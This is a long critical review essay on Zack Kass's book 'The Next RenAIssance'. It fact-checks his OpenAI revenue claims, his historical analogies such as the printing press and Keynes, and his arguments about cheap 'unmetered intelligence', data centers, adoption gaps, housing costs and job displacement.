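# Zack Kass's optimistic case for AI in "The Next RenAIssance"

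## Who Zack Kass is and how his book argues from history

Zack Kass is an American who ran the commercial side of OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. He left the following year and has since made his living advising companies on artificial intelligence and speaking about it at conferences. In *The Next RenAIssance* (2026), he argues that machine intelligence is becoming a cheap utility that people will use like tap water, which he calls unmetered intelligence. He thinks it could bring an age of abundance comparable to the European Renaissance, in which people compete less on being clever and care more about being kind, brave and present for one another.

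Kass bases his case first on history. He argues that human life has been getting better for centuries, that people find this hard to notice, and that today's fears resemble those of Europe just before the Renaissance. He has a history degree, but most of his authority with audiences comes from his time at OpenAI.

### From Berkeley to OpenAI

Kass began studying history at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005 and took a few computer science courses on the side. His first employer was CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight), a start-up that organised people to label data for training machine-learning systems. He met its chief executive at a poker game, started at $28 an hour assembling desks, and later built its sales organisation. In 2017 he moved to Lilt, a translation company with roots at Stanford that worked on early language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text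 to predict what words come next. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as one of its first hundred employees and became head of go-to-market.

The University of Virginia's *Zack Kass*, a profile from the business school where he is an executive-in-residence, credits him with building OpenAI's teams for sales, partnerships and customer success (the people who help a client put the product to use). "I know how the world adopts AI better than most people," he told the university in 2023. That seems fair, and his testimony is valuable on questions such as why a bank or a hospital hesitates to buy AI. But his published biographies mention no research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. His views on whether a very capable model will do what its makers want deserve about as much weight as those of any well-read person who has worked near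 the researchers.

Kass attributes ChatGPT's success to its ease of use. Interviewed for the Super Data Science Podcast's *Unmetered Intelligence is Heralding the Next Renaissance* (2026), he said that the product ran on a model already seven months old and involved no research breakthrough. The new part was the application, a chat window he compared to AOL's old instant messenger. His dates are consistent with OpenAI's statement at the launch that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. But the chat window was not the only change. OpenAI also described a step that Kass skips, in which human trainers ranked alternative answers and the company used the rankings to train the model further. His larger point still holds, because much of the capability had been available for months and few people cared until it became easy to use.

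Kass's claim that he helped OpenAI grow "from $1M to $2B in annual revenue" holds up less well, because he left before the company reportedly reached $2 billion. He had left by September 22, 2023, when Fortune ran his article *I left OpenAI to support the AI revolution* (2023). Three weeks earlier, Taylor (2023) had reported in Fortune that revenue was about $80 million a month, or a little under $1 billion a year. Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*, put the annualized figure at $1.3 billion in mid-October and $1.6 billion around the end of December. The $2 billion figure comes from a Financial Times story, relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI hits $2 billion revenue milestone* (2024), which dated the milestone to December. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later gave the same number for 2023, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's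 Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*.

The revenue figure is also a run rate, which The Irish Times' *OpenAI on track to hit $2bn revenue milestone as growth rockets* (2024) explained as the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's actual revenue for 2023 was far less because the company was growing so fast. Epoch AI, an industry research group, estimated that revenue grew at a rate of 13.8 times a year between March and December 2023, doubling roughly every three months. A fairer but still astonishing version of his claim would be that revenue grew from about $1 million to about $1 billion, annualized.

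It is hard to say how much of that growth was Kass's doing. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 was $28 million, so nearly all the growth came after ChatGPT. Aliisa Rosenthal, the company's head of sales, had joined a team of two. SaaStr's *ChatGPT Growth and How AI Is Changing the Way We Work* reports that her sales leads rose from 30 a week before ChatGPT to 10,000 a week after it. Kass more or less concedes that the demand didn't depend on him when he writes that after the launch the technology "no longer needed me to prove its value".

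### The speaking business and the book

Kass is now paid to explain AI to companies. In the book, he says he has worked with the leadership teams of more than 350 Fortune 1,000 companies. His speakers' bureau, BigSpeak, reported in *Zack Kass' Book The Next RenAIssance Is Officially Out Today* (2026) that he had reached more than 250 boardrooms and about 300,000 listeners over three years. The two counts may measure different things. His named clients include Coca-Cola, Morgan Stanley and Amgen.

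This gives him an interest in the message. Most of the clients who hire keynote speakers on AI are firms that have bought it or are about to, and they want the audience to leave willing to use it. *Zack Kass Is Now a National Bestselling Author* (2026), from his speakers' bureau BigSpeak, promises talks with "No fear-mongering" and ends by urging the reader to hire him. A speaker who thought companies should wait five years would get fewer bookings. Kass complains in the book that "Fear sells" in the news, but his own 2023 article in Fortune also appealed to fear, warning companies that they risked becoming obsolete and that "Every delay or doubt means missed opportunities."

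None of this makes Kass wrong, but his interest is a reason to check his figures, as it would be for a professional pessimist. He also does not simply repeat the views of OpenAI, his former employer. At a Gartner conference in Australia in September 2026, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). In the same speech, he asked the audience not to "buy into the hysteria" about safety.

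The argument predates the book. The 2023 article mentions an "AI-induced renaissance" and describes the Industrial Revolution as a source of "solace". The slides of a March 2025 keynote, *The Next Renaissance* (2025), include both the title and the phrase "unmetered intelligence". Kass wanted to use that phrase as the book's title, but his publisher thought most people wouldn't understand it. Wiley published the book on January 13, 2026, though some listings give 2025.

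The book has ten chapters in three parts. The five chapters of the first part cover the history of AI and a forecast of its next phases, the conditions for a good outcome, the costs, the promise, and open questions such as who gets the gains. The costs range from a superintelligence with the wrong goals to the loss of identity when a job disappears. The second part applies the thesis to education, banking, healthcare and work. The third is a single chapter of advice built on four principles, the first of which is "Go outside".

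Kass says the book sold 37,000 copies in its first month. BigSpeak, the bureau that books his talks, reported that it debuted at number 10 on USA Today's list and number 6 on the Los Angeles Times hardcover nonfiction list. Trade reviews were favorable. Kirkus Reviews called the book "guardedly optimistic" and "well-crafted" and found Kass forthright about the risks, while I-Connect007's *Dan's Biz Bookshelf* praised it for avoiding fear.

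Ordinary readers have been more critical. About three quarters of some 200 Goodreads ratings for *The Next Renaissance* are four or five stars, but reviewers complain that passages are repeated almost word for word and that the author seems out of his depth in some chapters. In a long and mostly friendly review, one reader objects to a Eurocentric history of education that leaves out Nalanda, the ancient Indian centre of learning, and adds that they got very tired of reading about the printing press. No economist, historian or AI researcher seems to have published a sustained critique, which is normal for a business book but leaves the historical claims mostly unexamined.

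### Keynes and the record of progress

Kass opens with "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", an essay that the British economist John Maynard Keynes published in October 1930, during the Depression. Keynes argued that the slump hid a long upward trend. He thought that within a century humanity might solve "the economic problem", the struggle to meet basic needs, and would then have to learn how to live well. Kass reads this as a prophecy that has largely come true and will be fulfilled further.

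Keynes correctly predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would rise between four and eight times in a hundred years. But he also expected the working week to shrink to about fifteen hours, and nothing like that has happened. Kass passes over this in his introduction, which is awkward because his own promise depends on abundance giving people more free time. Kass also writes that Keynes did not say exactly how the future would unfold. But Keynes was fairly specific about what drove the trend he was extending, which was capital growing at compound interest alongside steady technical improvement, and about what could stall it, including war and population growth.

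Kass also writes that two decades ago one person in four lived in extreme poverty, and that today fewer than one in ten do. His endnote cites Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that publishes development data, for a fall from 29.5% in 1997 to 9.1% in 2017, so his figure for "today" is from 2017 and his earlier one is nearly three decades old. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, and by that measure about one person in ten is still extremely poor, so his claim only just holds. He doesn't mention that the fall has slowed. China and the rest of Asia accounted for most of it, and a growing share of the people who remain poor live in sub-Saharan Africa, where progress has been much slower.

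Kass writes that more than 17 people per 1,000 died each year in 1900, against fewer than eight now, but the world series he cites begins in 1950. Seventeen per 1,000 matches the official American death rate for 1900, so he may have compared one country then with the whole world now. If so, he understated the decline, since the world rate in 1900 was almost certainly higher. Deaths per 1,000 is a poor measure anyway, because it depends on how young a population is. Life expectancy is a better one, and Kass is about right that it doubled in a century. He is also about right that literacy rose from 70% to nearly 90% in forty years.

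The record of progress is real, though Kass documents it somewhat carelessly. When he writes that well-being has improved "by nearly every measure", he means specifically survival, income and schooling. He said himself on the podcast that happiness tracked living standards for most of history but stopped doing so around 2010, especially in the richest countries.

### Why people do not see it

If things are so much better, why do so many people believe the opposite? Kass cites a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center in which up to 70% of people in some rich countries expected their children to be worse off than their parents. He blames four habits of mind:

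- **Negativity bias**, the tendency to weigh threats more heavily than opportunities. Ancestors who took a rustle in the grass for a predator lived longer than those who took it for wind.
- **Status quo bias**, a preference for the familiar even when the alternative is better. His example is the American attachment to feet and inches.
- **Rosy retrospection**, the habit of remembering the past as better than it was.
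- **The availability heuristic**, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A plane crash fills the news for weeks, and a malaria vaccine barely registers.

Psychologists have studied all four, and they help explain why people misjudge the past. They explain the Pew survey less well, because Pew asked about the next generation's finances in the respondent's own country. A French or American parent can know that poverty has collapsed in Asia and still expect their own children to struggle to afford a house. Kass partly agrees. In Jorgenson's *The Next Renaissance, AI Reality vs Hype, and a Movement of Hope*, a long interview from 2026, he described young people looking at their parents' homes and realizing they will never be able to buy one. He did not treat this as a cognitive error, and he wanted housing policy changed.

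A bias can explain why someone holds a belief without showing that the belief is false. Psychologists have also documented an optimistic bias, a tendency to expect one's own future to go better than the odds suggest. Kass acknowledges that his optimism is "rooted in my temperament and upbringing", and that he found the evidence for it later, at Berkeley.

### The late Middle Ages and the printing press

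In the book, Kass uses the Renaissance to represent simultaneous improvement in art, science and politics. Because it followed a dreadful period, he can tell worried audiences that people in the 14th century also had excellent reasons to think the world was ending. "The late Middle Ages were, by any measure, pretty bad," he said in McKinsey's *Author Talks*.

Kass explains the Renaissance roughly as follows. The compass and the caravel opened the oceans, the heavy plough and the mill fed growing towns, and gunpowder broke the power of knights in castles. Then the Black Death killed nearly half of Europe. The surviving peasants were scarce, so they could demand better wages and more freedom, or leave for the towns. A middle class grew there, the Church lost some of its hold, and printing spread the new learning. Kass finds today "remarkably similar", with its leaps in technology, wider access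 to knowledge and economic upheaval.

The problem is in the middle of that chain. Workers gained after the plague because there were fewer of them, whereas cheap machine intelligence greatly increases the supply of what knowledge workers sell. Workers may still benefit some other way, but the 14th century gives no reason to expect it. Kass grants that the comparison has "obvious analogous imperfections", but this one weakens the part of the story where ordinary people's lives improve.

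The printing press is his favourite example and the one he gets most wrong. On the podcast he said the Church made it illegal for a couple of hundred years and Gutenberg died without realizing it would matter much. In the book he writes that the press "wasn't produced en masse until 100 years after his death", which would mean the 1560s. That date is hard to reconcile with his claim a few pages later that mass printing spread ideas "rapidly across Europe" in time to help start the Renaissance.

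The printing press spread faster than many other complex technologies before modern times. Jeremiah Dittmar, in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), traced the arrival of presses city by city and found them in more than 200 European cities by 1500, 32 years after Gutenberg's death. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, in *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), estimated that Western European printers produced about 12.6 million books between 1454 and 1500.

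The Catholic Church did not ban the printing press either. The first press in Italy started work in 1465 inside a Benedictine abbey, while Gutenberg was still alive. In *Invited talk*, Yin noted a lecturer's point that the Church expected printing to help it produce more Bibles and indulgences. Popes did try to control what printers published. Innocent VIII ordered printers in 1487 to submit books for approval, and Rome issued its first Index of forbidden books in 1559. These controls on books would have been unnecessary if the press itself had been banned.

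Kass is right that mass literacy took centuries, and a wrong date in a keynote would usually be a minor error, but he bases an argument on this one. He told McKinsey that the delay between invention and use in the Renaissance "was a result of a policy issue, not a technology issue", and he expects the delay to be much shorter this time. By the correct dates, the printing press spread within a lifetime and no authority held it back for long, but its benefits were slow to reach most people. Dittmar found that cities with early presses grew much faster in the following century than similar cities without them, but he also noted that economists had found no evidence that printing raised overall productivity or income per person. Someone looking for a precedent for AI could reasonably conclude that adoption will be quick but broad gains will come late, which is less encouraging than Kass's account.

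### Whether the past can vouch for AI

Kass likes to ask audiences what day they would rather have been born than today, and few can name one. It is a good way to argue that today is the best day to be born, but it only compares the present with the past, so it doesn't settle his forecast that "tomorrow will be too".

Kass says AI is different from earlier technologies, so he can't easily use the usual, respectable defence of forecasts like his, which is that people have said "this time is different" about every technology and have been wrong. He writes that AI "may be the last technology that humans invent on our own" and that it will redefine what it means to be human. Ploughs, printing presses and steam engines did not go on to invent things themselves, so the more seriously one takes his description of AI, the less one can infer about it from those earlier cases. The argument from history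 also has a selection problem, because any civilization that can look back on a run of crises must have survived them, and it would see the same unbroken run whether the dangers had been small or it had been lucky.

History is better evidence for a more modest claim, that people living through such changes are bad at guessing who will gain. *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, raises an objection in its abstract that applies to both Kass and the pessimists, though it does not name him. It argues that both camps treat superintelligence as the turning point, while generative AI differs in kind from a human mind and causes upheavals of its own by making scarce things abundant. Yin's notes on the lecture list the typical errors of early observers, including the assumption that the powers of the day will control the new technology,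 as the Church wrongly assumed about printing.

Kass's answer to all this is that he is not making a prediction. "Progress is earned, not granted," he writes, and the good future is within reach "provided we choose to shape it". On the podcast he went further, saying people should talk about a better world "not because it's guaranteed" but because they have no other chance of getting there. On this view, optimism helps bring it about, because nobody funds a vaccine they think is impossible.

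That is the best form of his argument, but it fits poorly with the rest of the introduction. There he compares progress to a gondola that sways in the wind but is "always trending upward", and passengers do nothing to make a gondola rise. The argument is also limited because hope can change how hard people work on a problem, but not whether a given AI system has the goals its makers intended. And if progress has to be earned, some of the credit belongs to people who expected the worst. Kass gave an example when he told McKinsey that people forgive human error but not a machine's, and that this intolerance is why planes do not fall out of the sky.

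## How cheap intelligence is supposed to bring abundance

Kass forecasts that AI will bring abundance through a chain of causes. AI models get better and cheaper until intelligence becomes a utility. Scientists then make discoveries faster and prices fall, so people need less money to live and get some of their time back. The slides from Kass's 2025 keynote list the benefits in that order, from "Scientific Breakthroughs" through "Deflation" to "Time". He has good evidence for the start of the chain and much less for the rest.

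### From the light bulb to tap water

Kass thinks people miss what is coming because they mistake AI for an app. He told Jorgenson that ChatGPT is to AI what the light bulb was to electricity. Some people looked at the bulb and concluded that they could now work late, while others built factories. The comparison also suggests, though Kass does not say so, that the gains from AI may take decades to arrive. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American factories saw no large productivity gain from electricity until the 1920s, because their owners first had to redesign them around many small motors.

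*AI降临* (2026), an interview with the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, traces the phrase "unmetered intelligence" to an essay Kass wrote in 2021. He expects this intelligence to still cost something. "Nothing's free," he told Jorgenson, but he compared it to tap water, which a guest can use without getting a bill from the host.

The promise of cheap intelligence resembles an earlier one about electricity. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". That did not happen, and the phrase became a standing joke about nuclear power. Technologists nevertheless revived it for AI. Rao, in *Oozy Intelligence in Slow Time*, credits the writer Matt Webb with describing AI as intelligence too cheap to meter, and Stark (2024), in *Too cheap to meter?*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive,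 Sam Altman, hoping for a world where that is true. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, calls it part of the industry's "fantasy" and says it echoes earlier technological eras.

Altman has also described a future in which people buy intelligence on a meter, like electricity or water, according to the newsletter essay *Your next utility bill?*. Metered intelligence could still feel unmetered, as Kass promises. Most American homes have a water meter, but water feels unmetered because it is cheap and a household can only use so much of it. Intelligence is certainly getting cheap, but it is much less clear that people will ever have all they can use.

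### Falling prices and rising bills

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. The price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and late 2024, from about $20 per million tokens to 7 cents, according to Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Epoch AI measured several levels of ability and found prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

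Epoch AI has since become more cautious. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall in cost at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year, and warns that the earlier figures left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Small models that imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the trend may overstate the savings. Even so, if costs fall fivefold a year, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $400 in three years.

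Kass is right that a given level of ability gets cheaper very quickly, but customers do not keep buying the same thing. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens to answer a question, for $1. A year later, the price has fallen to $1 per million, but the customer now gives the job to an agent, a program that carries out many steps on its own. The agent uses 2 million tokens planning, searching and checking its work, which costs $2. The customer pays twice as much because usage rose twentyfold while the price fell tenfold. They may be delighted with the work, but they still have a reason to watch their spending.

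The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks this will be the normal pattern. In The Technium's *No Limit for Better*, he argues that people can get enough food, clothes and films but never enough intelligence, because they can always tell their AI agents to check the work again or improve it overnight. He compares AI to laptops, which cost about $1,000 for decades while the price of a transistor fell almost to nothing. Kelly expects people to pay a flat fee for the assistant they talk to, and use of the many agents behind it to be metered.

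There are signs of this already. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reported in November that Elon Musk and OpenAI were complaining about how much computing their new personal agents consume.

Kass has a reply, which is that people will not need to rent intelligence at all. When listeners worry that the owners of data centers will decide who gets it, he points out that he can run Kimi K2, a large Chinese model that anyone may download, on the Mac in his office. He told the Super Data Science Podcast so in March 2026. It takes a machine costing about $10,000 and a heavily compressed copy of the model, but the general point is sound. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. (The same freedom helps people with bad intentions, which Kass does worry about.)

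Yet in July Kass told Yicai that computing power was chronically short and, in the same list of trends, that models were getting smaller and cheaper to run. These remarks are consistent if last year's models are nearly free to use and this year's are scarce. Kass expects people to settle for last year's. His theory of "diminishing model returns" is that customers eventually stop caring about the next model because they are still absorbing the last one. That may well be true of someone drafting emails, but it is harder to believe of a laboratory looking for a cancer drug, and his argument that cheap intelligence will bring abundance depends on such laboratories.

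### Electricity, water and Abilene

Computing power is scarce partly because electricity is scarce. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the capacity of AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State draws at peak demand. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits*, writes that grid capacity is the main limit on new data centers in Europe. PBS's *Why communities are revolting against data centers* (2026) describes a fierce American backlash over power and water.

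Kass thinks the worry about water is mostly for show, and he is broadly right, though his figures are wrong. In Hala Taha's *Should You Be Scared of AI?*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said that about 67% of California's water goes to almonds. All the state's farms together use about four fifths of the water that people take, and almonds account for well under a quarter of that. But Stanford HAI's most alarming comparison supports him. It is that a year of running GPT-4o may use more water than 1.2 million people drink. At three liters a day each, those people drink about 1.3 billion liters a year, roughly what 300 acres of almond trees need, and California has more than a million acres of them.

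Kass is less convincing on energy. He told Taha that data centers use 3% of America's energy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put their share of the country's electricity at 4.4% in 2023 and projected 6.7% to 12% by 2028. National figures also don't show the effects near a data center. Kass told Jorgenson about a man from Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI's partners are building an enormous one. The man complained that the project had hired nobody local, that the town got none of the tax and that electricity had gone up 30%. Kass agreed it was "messed up", called it a policy issue and told him to call his congressman. These were one man's claims, and local officials had reportedly chosen to waive most of the property tax to attract the project. Still, a data center needs few people once it is running, so a town like Abilene can easily bear costs while the benefits go elsewhere.

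### What people will let machines do

Kass expects some of AI's abilities to exist before people use them. He separates the technological threshold, which is what a machine can do, from the societal threshold, which is what people want it to do or will let it do. The distance between them is the adoption gap. He told Yicai that this gap is widening because the technology is improving fast while policy and companies hold it back.

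His favorite illustration is the elevator. In his account, Elisha Otis was selling a safe one by 1854, but within a year building owners were asking to return theirs because nobody would ride. Otis then won people over by adding a mirror, music and an unnecessary operator. Much of this cannot have happened. Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854, but his firm did not install its first passenger elevator until 1857. Nobody could have piped in music before Edison invented the phonograph in 1877. Early elevators also needed operators to control the speed by hand and stop level with the floor.

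Jorgenson offered a better version in the same conversation, one that shows a real adoption gap. Engineers eventually made the operators unnecessary, but owners kept them for decades and changed their minds only after a strike.

Nuclear power is a less clear-cut example. Kass says the United States lacks abundant energy because "we decided on a policy basis we didn't want it". That is true of Germany, which closed its last working reactors in 2023. In America, orders for new reactors had nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Two reactors built with government support at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were finished seven years late and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Regulation explains some of that cost, so Kass is partly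 right, but a country that wants nuclear power can still find it too expensive.

He has studied self-driving cars most closely. About 1.3 million people die on the world's roads each year, he says, yet only 30% to 35% of Americans like the obvious remedy. He gives three reasons:

- People love being in control. He took researchers to Disneyland to watch Autopia, a noisy, smelly ride that small children adore because they get to steer.
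- The technology improves faster than the public can follow.
- People forgive human error but not a machine's.

All of this is plausible, and the cars are now good. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. That is too few miles to draw firm conclusions about deaths, since American roads average only a little over one per hundred million miles. But Kass exaggerates the benefit when he says the cars would save 7,000 American children a year. About 1,100 children aged 14 or under die on the roads annually. He also admits that the cars were "actually pretty bad" when he began his study, so people who distrusted them then were not being irrational.

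Radiology is Kass's weakest example. He told Jorgenson that he had embarrassed a radiologist at a conference who did not know that computer vision had "solved" every scan except the chest. The radiologist was closer to the truth. Regulators have approved hundreds of AI tools for radiology, but most do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke, and a doctor still signs the report. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI found more breast cancers and cut the reading workload by 44%, but radiologists still read the scans. Kass is also wrong about the exception, because automation has gone unusually far with chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European certification for software that reports healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

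Kass's two thresholds do not account for cost or reliability. He treats a gap between what a machine can do and what people do with it as evidence about attitudes or politics. In each of these cases, some of the gap existed because the machine was not ready or cost too much.

His related idea, the automation boundary, is more useful because it concerns what people would keep doing even if machines could do everything cheaply and well. At dinner tables, people most often say cooking, followed by exercise and putting children to bed. He also watched about 20 people shop at an expensive grocer in Santa Barbara. Most said they had bought their favorite water, toothpaste or tortilla chips, then admitted they had never tried another brand. He concludes that people will gladly hand over far more decisions than they expect to. He thinks political pressure determines where the boundary falls for a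 whole society.

### The five-year forecast

These delays shape what Kass expects by about 2031. He told Jorgenson that a cure for some terrible disease would come before self-driving cars were everywhere, and that there would be major breakthroughs in fusion and quantum computing. He expected heavily regulated industries to resist change and most daily work to stay roughly the same. "The physical world will feel largely the same," he said, while the academic world would change.

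The academic half already looks good. In October 2026, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI's help in November. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer, and nobody has to approve it or build anything.

Medicine is slower because AI can shorten the search for a drug, but testing it in patients still takes time. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that proteins based on its model's designs showed signs of binding to five targets in the laboratory, which is an early step towards a drug. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to find its lung-disease treatment rentosertib. It began testing the drug in people in 2021, and by 2025 it had published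 results from a mid-stage trial with 71 patients.

Kass thinks the wait could shrink too, because he says Covid proved that "we could push a drug to market in six months". The first vaccines took about eleven months, under emergency rules, and their trials produced results quickly because so many people were catching the virus. An Alzheimer's trial cannot go that fast. Kass also overstates what has happened so far. He told Taha that a single shot had cured an American baby of a deadly disease, thanks to gene editing and AI. The baby had three doses, and his doctors have been careful not to call it a cure.

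Kass is most certain that nobody could hold back a real cure, because people would riot. One test of this came in December 2013, when Gilead began selling a pill that cures hepatitis C, at $84,000 a course. People did not riot, even though the US Centers for Disease Control found nearly a decade later that only about a third of Americans diagnosed with the disease had been cured.

Self-driving cars have reached the market before the cure. By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Kass could still win his bet, because self-driving cars are still far from being available everywhere.

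### Housing, healthcare and education

An ordinary family would benefit from all this through lower prices. Kass often points out that a television that once cost $10,000 now costs $100. He says housing, healthcare and education are exceptions that have become 280% more expensive in thirty years, and he blames politicians. That single figure is too simple. The official American price index for medical care has risen by about 160% in that time, while prices in general have roughly doubled. But he is right that these bills frighten people and that cheaper gadgets do not make up for them.

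Kass would make it easier to build housing by issuing more permits, raising height limits and requiring fewer parking spaces. He would also tax second homes to drive out speculators. There is good evidence for building more. Rents in Austin, for example, fell sharply after a construction boom. The evidence for the tax is weaker. Kass says it worked in Vancouver, where a tax on empty homes did push some owners to rent or sell, but the city remains one of the least affordable in North America. Kass also criticizes New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, for trying to limit demand, which is how the tax works.

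Kass also gets the history of homebuilding wrong. He told Taha that America built 17 million homes in the 1990s and only 6 million in the 2000s because politicians blocked construction. Builders completed about 15 million in the 2000s. Homebuilding collapsed after the 2008 crash, which had more to do with bad mortgages than with zoning.

Kass told Yicai that he would move triage and scan reading from hospitals to phones and clinics, where they cost less. That is a sensible use of cheap intelligence, and tutoring software might do something similar for schools. But hospitals and schools spend most of their money on staff. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that when other industries become more productive, wages rise everywhere, including in jobs like nursing and teaching, where an hour's work produces about what it always did. Those services then become more expensive compared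 with everything else. Cheap intelligence could make this worse if it makes the rest of the economy much more productive but changes nursing little.

Cheap intelligence also lowers only the part of a price that covers thinking. If design, paperwork and management hypothetically made up a fifth of the cost of a house, free intelligence would cut the price by a fifth at most. Robots might one day lower the cost of construction, as Kass hopes, but they cannot make more land in Santa Barbara. If AI makes people richer, they will probably bid more for the land there.

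Kass acknowledges most of this. He told Taha that, apart from new drugs, it was "pretty hard to think of a technology" that would change the cost of living under the present political restrictions. He told Jorgenson that the restrictions last because cheaper housing would lower the value of many parents' homes, and those parents vote.

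## What he expects for work, identity and schooling

Cheap AI would lower prices partly by doing the work of people who think for a living. Kass accepts this and likes to point out that most people want every job automated except their own. But he doesn't believe these workers will become poor. "We are facing an identity displacement crisis, not a job displacement crisis," he told McKinsey. Identity displacement is his term for the loss of self-worth and purpose people feel when a machine takes over the work that defined them.

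### The dockworkers' strike

Kass's main evidence is a strike in October 2024, when nearly 50,000 dockworkers shut ports on the American East and Gulf coasts. In *The real cost of job automation isn’t economic, it’s identity* (2026), an excerpt from the book, he writes that their union wanted only a guarantee that the jobs would continue to exist, not higher wages or safer conditions. Of the seven members he then interviewed, five thought they could find gainful work elsewhere, and four said community was the most important part of the job.

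In fact the union wanted a lot more money. When the strike began, Fortune (2024) reported that the union was holding out for a 77% raise over six years, against an offer of 50%. The strikers went back to work after three days, once the employers had agreed to about 62%, and left automation for later talks.

The seven men who chose to reply are also a small sample, and workers who can find another job may not find one that pays as well. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Years later, the workers were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. Kass's claim that "Everyone would benefit economically from port automation" leaves out losses like these. The benefits are also uncertain. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report from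 the US government's auditors, describes mixed effects on performance, including one port where the automated equipment worked more slowly than conventional equipment.

*Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, gives better evidence for identity displacement than Kass does. It uses a long-running German survey to study unemployed people who reached retirement. Their lives barely changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became noticeably more satisfied when they went from being unemployed to being pensioners. So Kass is right that losing a job hurts in ways money doesn't explain, but workers who lose their jobs usually lose money as well.

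(He also cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 51% of Americans called their job central to their identity. Pew's figure for workers who considered it extremely or very important to their identity was 39%. In the same survey 51% were highly satisfied with their jobs, so he may have mixed up the two.)

### Which jobs go first

Kass told McKinsey that one of three things will happen. Society may automate a great deal of work, in which case the economy booms and people have to decide how to share the gains. It may automate very little and stagnate. Or it may automate some jobs and protect others, which he thinks would be tricky because people who lost their work would still have to queue at a post office that nobody was allowed to automate. He calls this the distribution problem, a phrase that covers both who gets the money and who loses their job.

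He expects politics to decide the second question. He told Jorgenson that the first people to lose their jobs will be those with the weakest unions and the least political protection. Software engineers got rich so quickly that they never organized, and he doubts any politician will defend Microsoft employees who earn $500,000 a year. Truck drivers have more protection because the public sympathizes with them, and lawyers because they write the laws. He told Taha that such protection covers 1.5 million jobs in the United States and 7 million in Europe, but he gave no source for either number.

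The dockworkers are his example of strong protection. He says they won a four-year "stay of execution", about the time left on their contract when he said it. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reported that the six-year deal runs until September 30, 2030, and rules out fully automated terminals and equipment. But according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, employers may introduce limited automation if they also guarantee union jobs.

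That kind of bargain has a long history. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in return for job guarantees and money for early retirement. Kass treats unions mainly as an obstacle to automation, but this union was solving his distribution problem by getting its members a share of the gains.

### Are the job fears overblown?

When McKinsey asked Kass what AI means for new graduates, he replied that many job fears are overblown, and "terribly overblown" on a macro basis. The evidence so far mostly supports his view of the economy as a whole, but it mostly goes against him on new graduates.

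In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment by age from late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even after the economists allowed for changes that affected a whole firm. In an update later that year, they put the fall at 16%. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

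The 16% fall is relative to employment in the least exposed jobs, so it is not the share of these people who lost their jobs. If employment in the least exposed jobs grew from 100 to 110, a 16% relative fall would mean that employment in the most exposed jobs went from 100 to about 92. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as higher interest rates and overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic. The economists found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes overhiring a less likely explanation.

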